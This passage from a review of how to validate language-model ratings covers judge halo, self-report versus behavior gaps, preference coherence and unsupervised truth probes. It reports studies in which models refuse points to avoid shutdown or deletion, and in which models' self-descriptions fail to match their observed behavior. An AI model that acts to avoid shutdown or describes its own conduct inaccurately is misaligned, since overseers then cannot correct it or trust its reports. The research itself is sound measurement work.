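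This may be partly because all eight ratings that go into alpha come from one instruction. If that instruction gives the model a peculiar impression of a participant, the impression raises alpha but lowers agreement with scores from other instructions. If the model formed the same wrong impression under every instruction, its ratings would still pass both tests.

Lin then tested whether this stability could replace the questionnaires for choosing a rater. Before analyzing the new interviews, Lin decided to pick, for each model, the setup whose scores agreed best across instructions. This setup had a higher AUC than the model's median setup for 9 of the 11 models, mostly because the rule avoided setups that used letters. But the rule always chose setups that used probability-weighted averages, while the comparison group also included cruder ones. Lin also compared the rule's choice with a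 sensible default that used the questionnaire's own wording, digits, the participant's speech and weighted averages. The rule's choice had a higher AUC than this default for only 5 of the 11 models, and its AUC was 0.004 lower on average. Instability therefore helped identify bad setups, but choosing the most stable setup was no better than using the default.

Even accurate raters often disagreed about individuals. Two raters with AUCs of at least 0.70 gave opposite screening results for 40% of participants on average. Most of this disagreement arose because some raters scored people higher overall than others did. When Lin made each rater select the same number of people, the disagreement fell to 18%. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in total scores, while stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5%. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant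 "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of positive screens by a median of 21 percentage points.

Lin used questionnaires from 40 participants to reset each rater's cut-off. This raised average accuracy on the remaining participants from 61% to 75% and reduced disagreement between raters from 40% to 20%.

All these figures depend on treating the questionnaire as correct, though it is a self-report and not a diagnosis. If a participant played down their symptoms on the form but described them in the interview, a rater that noticed would be counted as wrong. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so we don't know how well people would have done at the same task. We also can't tell from the questionnaire whether the ratings are about depression in particular. Only 4% of raters had scores that correlated significantly more strongly with the depression questionnaire than with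 one on post-traumatic stress, but the two questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.84, which makes them very hard to tell apart. Participants who talked more also got more positive screens than their questionnaires predicted, possibly because the raters were responding to the length of the transcript rather than its content.

### How much halo models have

Lin's alpha doesn't separate halo from a real relation between symptoms. *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit from August 2026 with a plan fixed before data collection, tried to remove the real relation first. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies, three times each. The audit then fitted a statistical model in which the chance of a score depends on a few additive terms:

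$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability of score $k$, $\theta$ is the essay's overall quality, $\alpha$ is the judge's severity, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the competency, $\rho$ is the effect of the particular run, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to get from score $k-1$ to $k$. We can use these terms to calculate the score we expect a judge to give an essay on each competency. The residual is the actual score minus the expected one.

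Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals over the ten pairs of competencies. The residuals correlate if a judge who scores an essay higher than expected for grammar also tends to score it higher than expected for argument and every other competency. Residual halo leaves out the part of the correlation between scores that arises because good writers are good at several things.

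The twelve models' residual halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Models with more halo agreed slightly less with the essays' human scores. The correlation calculated from the audit's figures is about −0.4, but it is based on only twelve models, whose agreement with people varied little, from 0.47 to 0.56.

The planned comparison seemed to show that models have more halo than trained people. The human figure was 0.15, averaged over raters of two sets of English essays, and the models' average exceeded it by slightly more than the 0.10 that the plan required. But the people and the models had scored different essays on different traits. The audit therefore had 11 of the models score the English essays on the traits the people had used, and recalculated everything together. This reversed the result:

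| Essays | Models' residual halo | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model had more halo than the more halo-prone person on either set. However, the human raters' figures had also changed, rising from between 0.00 and 0.26 when analyzed alone to between 0.36 and 0.59 with the models. This is probably because the residuals depend on the estimate of each essay's quality. That estimate absorbs the people's overall opinion of the essay when only their scores go into it, but mostly reflects the models' opinion when 11 models and two people contribute. A person who likes an essay more than the models do will then have positive residuals on every trait, which looks like halo. So the second comparison may be unfair to people, just as the first may have been unfair to models.

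The audit calls the question unresolved. It also acknowledges that the second comparison was unplanned and came after the first had produced an unfavorable result for the models. For now, there is no good evidence that models show more halo than trained raters, though models clearly show some.

Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced halo. Across six of the cheaper models, the median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Separate runs, like those in the example of the 100 questions, should therefore reduce halo but not remove it.

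*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger pattern. Four models judged answers to the 500 difficult requests in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that ranks chatbots. In a single response, the judge compared an answer with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the scores had a rank correlation above 0.93. Alpha, calculated for each criterion across questions, was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style. These scores were very reliable by the usual standards, but together they gave little more information than a single score would.

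These are raw correlations, so they include any real relation between the criteria. A strong chatbot's answers may well be more correct, more complete and better written than a weak one's. In the essay audit, raw correlations between competencies were 0.48 to 0.79 for models and 0.54 to 0.74 for the raters of the English essays. These are well below 0.93, but the task was different. Unless correctness and style really correlate at 0.93 in these answers, the judges' errors on the two criteria must be partly shared. Without human ratings of the same answers, we can't say how much of the error is shared, or whether people would have done better.

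One overall impression can't fully explain the five scores, because it should then determine the overall verdict too. The scores accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts, but only 10% to 13% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's when it didn't reason first. Unreadable answers may contribute to the low figure, since Feuer and colleagues recorded them as having no preference. When they had the criteria scored one at a time, the raw scores changed considerably but the chatbots stayed in the same order, which suggests that the rankings don't depend on scoring everything at once. The stable order doesn't show whether the criteria became more distinct, because five scores that all reflected one impression would also produce it.

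### Using some ratings to explain others

Coherence between ratings is more informative when we know how people's ratings of the same items are related. Research on generic sentences, which make a claim about a kind of thing, provides such a comparison. People accept "Lions have manes" but not "Lions are male", even though more lions are male than have manes. In a 2022 study, Ryu, Yang and Park explained such judgments with two other ratings. Prevalence, $P$, is how likely a lion is to have a mane, from 0 to 100. Cue validity, $C$, is how likely an animal with a mane is to be a lion, from −3 to 3. For sentences that describe a feature, acceptability from −3 to 3 was roughly

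$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01PC$$

A feature with a prevalence of 30 and a cue validity of 0 gets −0.61, so people tend to reject the sentence. With a cue validity of 2, the same prevalence gives 1.11, so they tend to accept it. Because of the last term, prevalence matters less when cue validity is high. Raising prevalence from 30 to 90 adds 2.4 points when cue validity is 0 and 1.2 when it is 2.

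Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked 12 models to rate acceptability, prevalence and cue validity in separate prompts. The table covers the 64 sentences about features in Ryu and colleagues' set. The second column shows the percentage of variation in each model's acceptability ratings explained by its own ratings of prevalence and cue validity. For people, the figure is 55%. The other columns show how each rating correlates with people's.

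| Model | Acceptability explained | Acceptability | Prevalence | Cue validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
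| GPT-4.1 | 18% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 12% | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5% | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

Models whose ratings fit together better also tended to match people more closely on acceptability, with a correlation of about 0.65 between the two measures. For prevalence, the correlation is only about 0.16. GPT-4.1 and the two newest models are among the four with the most humanlike prevalence ratings, but all three showed much less of the expected relation than people did. If we had used coherence to find the models with good prevalence ratings, we would have missed these three.

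Noise explains part of the low coherence here, because each model gave one whole-number rating per item, while the human figures are averages over many people. The models also gave weight to whether the sentence is true, which the formula leaves out, so low coherence doesn't mean that they answered at random. When Abassy and colleagues added ratings of factual accuracy and three other properties, the six ratings together explained 42% to 85% of the variation. The models rejected up to a quarter of the sentences they rated as accurate, which suggests that their accuracy ratings weren't simply acceptability ratings under another name.

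Comparing the models' ratings of one property with people's ratings of another gives better evidence of tracking. People's ratings of prevalence and cue validity predicted the models' acceptability ratings more strongly than the models' own ratings of prevalence and cue validity did. A halo effect in the models couldn't produce this relation, so their judgments must respond to something that people's ratings also reflect. However, the human ratings appeared in 2022, and some models may have seen them in training.

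Abassy and colleagues also looked for connections between the ratings inside six of the smaller models. For each rating, they found the corresponding direction in a model's activations, shifted the activations along it and measured the change in the acceptability rating. Shifting toward higher prevalence, cue validity or accuracy raised acceptability in every model. Shifting toward "claims more than is warranted" lowered it, even though that question uses the same scale, so the direction represented more than a tendency to give high numbers. The ratings therefore influence one another or share causes within the model, which would be true whether the ratings were accurate or coherently mistaken.

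### Coherence within a questionnaire but not beyond it

The generics study compared ratings of the same sentences. Questionnaires about values or personality are supposed to predict answers in other situations too, but they have done this poorly for models.

MINT Lab's research review *Language Model Moral Competence* describes an early study, from 2024, in which Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about abstract moral values and another about concrete cases. Within each questionnaire, the models' answers were about as consistent as people's, as measured by alpha. But the models' abstract values explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their concrete judgments, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Campbell and Fiske's trait-by-method table would have revealed the same problem, because the models' answers were coherent only within each questionnaire.

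But the comparison with people may be too harsh. People differ in their values, so someone who cares unusually about loyalty should show it on both questionnaires. The alpha for a single model presumably comes from repeated sets of its answers, which may differ mainly by chance. If one run scores higher on loyalty than another, there's no reason to expect the same difference between separate runs of the second questionnaire.

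Comparing many models avoids this difficulty. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times, each time in a new conversation. A hundred of the questions formed five coherent groups, with alphas from 0.93 to 0.97. The groups were almost the same when Contreras derived them separately from each half of the runs.

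Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to 20 everyday prompts. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses for the five traits, and three language-model judges rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-description and people | Self-description and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
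| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The models' descriptions of themselves had almost no relation to how people rated their responses. The average correlation was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People's ratings were somewhat noisy, but perfect self-descriptions would still have correlated with them at 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Guardedness is the clearest failure, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as far more guarded.

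Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 71% of the maximum possible given the noise, though its interval includes zero. Self-described verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in a model's responses, so length alone does not explain any agreement between people's ratings and the questionnaire.

Contreras also measured the same tendencies with short scenarios in which the model chose one of four actions. Even there, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the direct questions, with an average correlation of −0.07. Models may answer questionnaires differently from ordinary requests. The 20 prompts may also have given the models too few chances to show some traits.

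The results for responsiveness, which roughly means being an engaged and helpful assistant, raise a further problem about outside measures. The models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so a researcher who had used only the model judges might have concluded that the questionnaire worked. The difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.04$) and persisted when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, but it is one test among several on only 25 models. One possible explanation is that language models share an idea of what a good assistant is like, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they judge one another. If so, ratings by other language models are a poor substitute for people's when we want to know whether a coherent set of answers is also accurate.

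## Experiments that change the property or only the wording

Most of the studies so far used essays, interviews and exam questions without altering them. In such material, surface features often correlate with the property of interest. Complex exam questions tend to be longer than simple ones. If length correlates with the number of steps at 0.6, and a model rates complexity purely by length, its ratings will also correlate with the number of steps at 0.6. They may also predict errors, if questions with more steps cause more of them. A correlation with an outside measure therefore can't show by itself whether the model is rating complexity or length.

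Changing the questions can help show whether a model's ratings track complexity or length. If we add a step to a question without making it longer, a rating that tracks complexity should rise, while a rating based on length should stay the same. If we add words but no steps, only the rating based on length should rise.

People's judgments don't solve the problem either, because surface features partly predict them too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple programs on features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. On four public datasets for testing judges, the programs picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure was for MT-Bench, whose labels are people's votes.

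### Relevant and irrelevant edits

Chen and colleagues measure two things about a judge:

$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{irrelevant edit}), \qquad R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{relevant edit})$$

A judge that tracks the property should score high on both $S$ and $R$. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Neither score limits the other, so years of work on making judges more stable may not have made them more responsive to the property they judge.

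The judges in the experiment decided whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin. A relevant edit could widen the claim to all basins or strengthen it by deleting "may". An irrelevant edit could change the formatting, make the wording more formal or reorder the clauses.

One language model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three people then decided which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supports, without knowing which was the edit. Chen and colleagues kept 246 of 288 relevant edits and 96 of 190 irrelevant ones. They dropped two kinds of irrelevant edit that made sentences longer, because the three people disagreed too often about whether these changed the claim. Some of the padding in an early batch did change it, such as "as is well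 known", which adds a claim that the evidence may not support.

Seven models then graded the sentences, which came from four domains. Chen and colleagues turned each model's grades into verdicts, using a cut-off chosen so that at least 90% of that model's verdicts stayed the same after the irrelevant edits.

| Judge | Same verdict after irrelevant edit | Different verdict after relevant edit | Claim made wider | Claim made stronger |
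|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

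On average, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed after only 31.9% of relevant ones. Llama 4 Scout was the least responsive to relevant edits, but it would have tied for first in a test of stability alone.

The judges did respond to the property, though, since their verdicts changed nearly six times as often after relevant edits as after irrelevant ones. The figure of 0.319 probably understates their response, because a grade can fall without crossing the cut-off. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current models may do better. The figure of 0.945 is probably too high, because it covers only three mild kinds of edit and excludes changes in length, which other studies have found to affect judges' verdicts.

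The judges could be responding to relevant edits partly through surface associations. Their verdicts changed most often (44.5% of the time) when an edit strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", or extended the claim to a new domain, and least often (21.0%) when an edit removed a hedge. A model that had only learned to treat the word "all" as a sign of an unsupported claim would do well on the quantifier edits. To rule this out, we would need to test the judges on sentences in which the evidence does support "all".

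### The same answers in 23 languages

A judge's scores may be stable under one kind of irrelevant edit and not under another. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, changed the language, using questions and answers that professionals had translated from English into 22 other languages. Four language models graded the answers from 1 to 5, and four reward models (programs trained to score answers) graded them on their own scales.

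The language models' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the most and least generously graded languages. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest scores, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Languages with less text on the web generally got higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of web pages was −0.81. GPT-4.1 mini, tested separately, showed the same pattern, with a range of 0.63 points on safety questions.

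When Zhou and colleagues applied a single pass mark to all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points. One reward model scored a poor answer to a loaded question about free speech −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so it passed in Ukrainian. The usual test of these judges would not detect this problem, because it measures only how often a judge scores the better of two answers higher. Accuracy on that test was often above 90%, and this reward model ranked the better answer first in both languages.

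A rating can respond both to quality and to an irrelevant feature, such as the language of the question. Within one language, the irrelevant part is nearly constant and has little effect on correlations. But in a set that mixes languages, a language that raised both complexity and uncertainty ratings would make the two ratings correlate more strongly, even if the questions were equally complex in every language.

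Zhou and colleagues also found that answers tended to get higher scores when the models were less certain of the text, as measured by the probabilities they assigned to its words. This didn't fully explain the differences between languages, but it suggests that a model's uncertainty about a text can affect its ratings of something else.

Experimenters can also keep the surface features the same and change the underlying facts. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), language models chose between sums in two invented currencies after learning what people had chosen. In one study, the people preferred one currency. In another, they had simply taken the larger sum, such as 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, so their choices didn't show which currency they liked. The models favored the currency people had chosen almost as strongly in the second study (an effect of 0.72 standard deviations) as in the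 first (0.82). They responded to which currency people had picked and largely ignored why.

### Whether coherent choices reveal values

Preferences are a harder case because we have no outside measure of what a model "really" values, so researchers have relied heavily on coherence. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 models choose which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 outcomes such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders.

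They then fitted a utility to each outcome, meaning a number for how much the model values it. The utility of $x$ follows a bell curve with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$, and the chance that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. If the mean for $x$ is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict choices, the more coherent the choices are.

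Coherence increased with the models' size and ability. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. The utilities also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors or relabeled the options. They ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They also report that GPT-4o's choices imply a willingness to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

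An absence of cycles in a model's choices is weaker evidence that its judgments track a real property than it seems. A model that always chose the shorter description would never produce a cycle, because lengths have a fixed order. Its choices would fit a utility function perfectly, and the order would mostly survive rewording and translation. The same is true of any rule that gives each description a single number, such as a score for how pleasant its words usually sound.

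Other results in the paper are harder to explain this way. The models also chose between gambles, such as one with equal chances of paying $100 and nothing. In larger models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. Length alone would not produce this pattern. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

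A common objection to forced choices is that someone who rejects both options, or doesn't care, still has to pick one, so the pick may mean nothing. Mazeika and colleagues address the case of indifference. They found that when models had no clear preference, they often chose the same letter in both orders, with GPT-4o favoring A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoring B. Averaging over the two orders turns this into a 50–50 split, and it made the utilities fit much better. Mazeika and colleagues infer that models choose a fixed letter to express indifference. But averaging would improve the fit just as well if the models had a bias toward one letter, like the bias Lin's depression study exposed by reversing the answer letters. Averaging also doesn't answer the objection that people and models may act differently when a choice has real consequences.

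Later work has partly answered it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had models choose between real tasks instead of descriptions of outcomes, and again found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. It also cites another 2026 study that found only moderate coherence in such choices.

### Improving one option by steps

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the same kind of preferences by altering the options. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A, A+, to B. If it instead prefers B to A+, A+ to A, and A to B, its preferences form a cycle.

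They built 100 "ladders" from Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. Each ladder has seven versions of one outcome, ordered from worst to best. In one ladder, the worst version is a human feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes, and the best is a human feeling the most intense happiness of their life for ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, people reviewed them, and the researchers kept only the ladders whose versions GPT-5.5 ranked in the intended order.

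The tested models first compared versions from the same ladder and chose the better one 97.3% of the time. They then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. The chance of choosing a version should never fall as the version improves, but on average this held for only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences.

| Model | Reasoning | Better version chosen | Never falls | Significant upward trend |
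|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | On | 97.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
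| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | Off | 98.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Average of all 16 settings | | 97.3% | 59.5% | 77.2% |

In an example from *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between the human's happiness and saving one alligator from death. It became less likely to choose the happiness when it increased from "mild, low-key happiness" to ordinary happiness, and again when it increased from the happiest the human had felt so far to even happier than that.

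The gap between 97.3% and 59.5% comes partly from how the two tests work. The first counts single comparisons, while a sequence fails the second if it contains even one fall in seven steps. Chance alone can cause a fall. If a model's true probability of choosing the ladder's version rose evenly from 20% to 80%, most sequences based on 20 independent trials per step would still contain at least one. Chance probably matters less here, because the researchers turned off random sampling and the models usually made the same choice in nearly every trial. But Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighboring versions may also be too similar for their order to matter.

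The 97.3% is also weak evidence of stable values. When two descriptions differ only in how intense the happiness is, words like "faint" and "slight" indicate the answer, but a comparison with an alligator's life has no such cue.

A high score on the harder test can also be misleading, because a model whose choices didn't respond to the steps at all would have no falling sequences and would get 100%. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed little from the worst version to the best, and it had the fewest sequences with a significant upward trend. That isn't necessarily a fault, since someone could reasonably think that no ten minutes of happiness outweighs a life. Turning on reasoning raised the score of all three GPT-5.4 models and lowered their share of upward trends, so some of the improvement may come from flatter sequences.

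When Ajayi and colleagues used part of the data to predict the rest, a version's place on its ladder helped predict the models' choices for about 95% of ladders. The models seem to track how good an outcome is, but not so consistently that each small improvement makes them more likely to choose it.

This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' low rate of cycles. Three outcomes drawn from a varied set of 500 will often differ so much in value that a small inconsistency won't create a cycle. Neighboring steps on a ladder are close enough together for small inconsistencies to matter. The two studies do disagree about the effect of model size. Within the GPT-5.4 family, Mini scored higher than the full model with reasoning on or off. One family of models can't settle that question, especially because developers often train smaller models on the output of larger ones.

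Models can respond very steadily when the improvement is easy to count. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025), a language model played a bidder, and its valuations of a bundle of goods rose consistently as the researchers added items and fell as they removed them.

### Penalties in a game for points

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, varied how a choice would affect the model itself. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In most versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 brought free time. Each model made 50 choices at every intensity.

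An intensity of 0 meant no penalty, so choices at that level show whether a model responds to the penalty or only to the word. Claude Opus 4.1 passed this test for deletion, taking the 3 points at intensity 0 and refusing them at every higher level. GPT-4o did much worse on shutdown. The curve that Mikaelson and colleagues fitted to its choices implies that it took the 3 points only about 10% of the time even at intensity 0. The word "shutdown" alone seems to have deterred it, as surface association predicts.

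Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, 23 showed a statistically significant effect of intensity, but Mikaelson and colleagues classed only five as coherent trade-offs and 26 as no trade-off. Their standard is strict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the points to never taking them as restrictions on its capabilities increased, but they classed this as "weak" because the change was irregular. A model that always takes the points isn't incoherent either, since it was instructed to maximize them.

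Models might also avoid shutdown only because it would stop them from earning points later. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by telling the models that it was the final round, which should have removed that reason. The models' choices changed in ways that didn't fit this explanation, so they don't seem to come from planning for future points alone.

### A study of complexity and uncertainty ratings

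The same approach could work for the 100 exam questions. The following design is an illustration, and its questions and figures are invented.

We start with 200 questions that a model sometimes gets wrong and write several versions of each. Easy examples show the idea:

- *Original.* "Anna buys 3 notebooks at $4 each. How much does she pay?"
- *More words, same steps.* "On her way home on Tuesday, Anna buys 3 notebooks at $4 each. How much does she pay?"
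- *One more step, same length.* "Anna buys 3 notebooks at $4 each. How much change from $20?"
- *More formal, same steps and length.* "Anna purchases 3 notebooks at $4 each. What sum does she pay?"

For questions of fact, we add a version that is harder but no more complex. For example, we ask for the boiling point of gallium instead of water.

The model rates every version for complexity, uncertainty and, as a control, how formal the wording is, with each rating in a separate conversation. It then answers each version 50 times, which gives us an error rate. We measure the error rate because an edit may have effects we didn't intend, such as extra words that distract the model and cause real errors, and because the link between complexity and error varies too much between sets of questions for us to assume it.

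| Comparison | If the ratings track the properties | If they come from surface association |
|---|---|---|
| Both ratings in one conversation or in two | The correlation is about the same | The correlation is about the same if word associations cause it, and weaker in separate conversations if the model was copying |
| More words, same steps | Complexity stays the same, and uncertainty changes only if the error rate does | Both rise if the model associates length with difficulty |
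| One more step, same length | Complexity rises, and uncertainty rises if the error rate does | Neither changes, unless the new words sound harder |
| Obscure fact, same steps | Only uncertainty rises, along with the error rate | Both rise if the unfamiliar word sounds difficult |
| More formal wording | Only the formality rating rises | Complexity and uncertainty rise too |
| Changes in uncertainty ratings against changes in error rates | Uncertainty rises most where errors rise most | The two changes have little relation |

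Comparing each question with its own altered version removes most of the differences between questions. If the change in rating has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across questions, the average change over 200 questions has a standard error of $1.5/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.11 points. A true average change of 0.3 points would usually be detectable.

Suppose that an extra step raises the complexity rating by 1.2 points, the uncertainty rating by 1.0 and the error rate by 8 percentage points. Suppose also that obscure facts raise the error rate by 25 percentage points but the uncertainty rating by only 0.1. We would then conclude that the uncertainty rating mostly tracks complexity, although the first result alone would suggest that both ratings track what they should. The correlation between the two ratings of the original questions could be 0.70 whether or not the uncertainty rating mostly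 tracked complexity.

The edits need checking, since Chen and colleagues had to discard many of theirs. A worked solution would show whether a new version has the intended number of steps. The extra steps should also take many forms. If they always involved calculating change from $20, a model could pass by associating the word "change" with harder questions.

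## Methods that search for the most coherent answers

In the studies described so far, researchers collected a model's answers and then measured how coherent they were. Some methods instead use coherence to choose the answers. Their developers hope to apply them to questions that people can't answer reliably, for which an outside measure may not exist.

### Contrast-consistent search

A model that learns to imitate people will repeat their misconceptions, even if its activations also represent which statements are true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find that representation without using any labels for which statements were true. They expected it to give a statement and its negation opposite truth values, which few other features do.

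Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. It records the model's activations for both copies, then subtracts the average activations for all the "Yes" copies or all the "No" copies, so that the added word matters less. A linear probe turns the results into two probabilities, $p^+$ that "Yes" is correct and $p^-$ that "No" is. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average over all questions of

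$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The squared difference is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the loss also penalizes the smaller of the two probabilities.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Penalty for not adding up to 1 | Penalty for lack of confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
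| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss stays the same if we exchange $p^+$ and $p^-$ for every question, so it can't distinguish between two opposite sets of answers. This is a simple case of the alternative-systems objection. Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever set was more accurate on the test questions, though they also describe a way to choose between them without labels.

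Across five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' direct answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for their bias toward one answer, and probes trained on the correct answers were right 83.7% of the time. Misleading prompts also affected the probes less. When the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's direct answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

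### Arbitrary features with a perfect score

The probes had clearly found something related to truth. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't favor truth over any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, let $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ if a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is 0, its lowest possible value.

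They also proved that any probe, however imperfect, has counterparts with the same loss that give any other set of answers we like. Wherever we want a different answer, we replace both probabilities with 1 minus their value. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, for example, become 0.2 and 0.7, which miss a total of 1 by the same amount. (This proof uses a slightly corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities symmetrically.)

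The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them. A linear probe probably can't work out from a model's activations whether a question has an even number of letters. So Farquhar and colleagues planted features that a probe could find. They had the model Chinchilla read movie reviews, with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added to each prompt at random. The probes no longer did better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

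In a more realistic version, the prompt said that Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have been detecting her opinion itself, since a probe could get the same result by detecting whether her word matched the proposed answer. Probes trained on correct labels still predicted sentiment well, so the activations contained that information.

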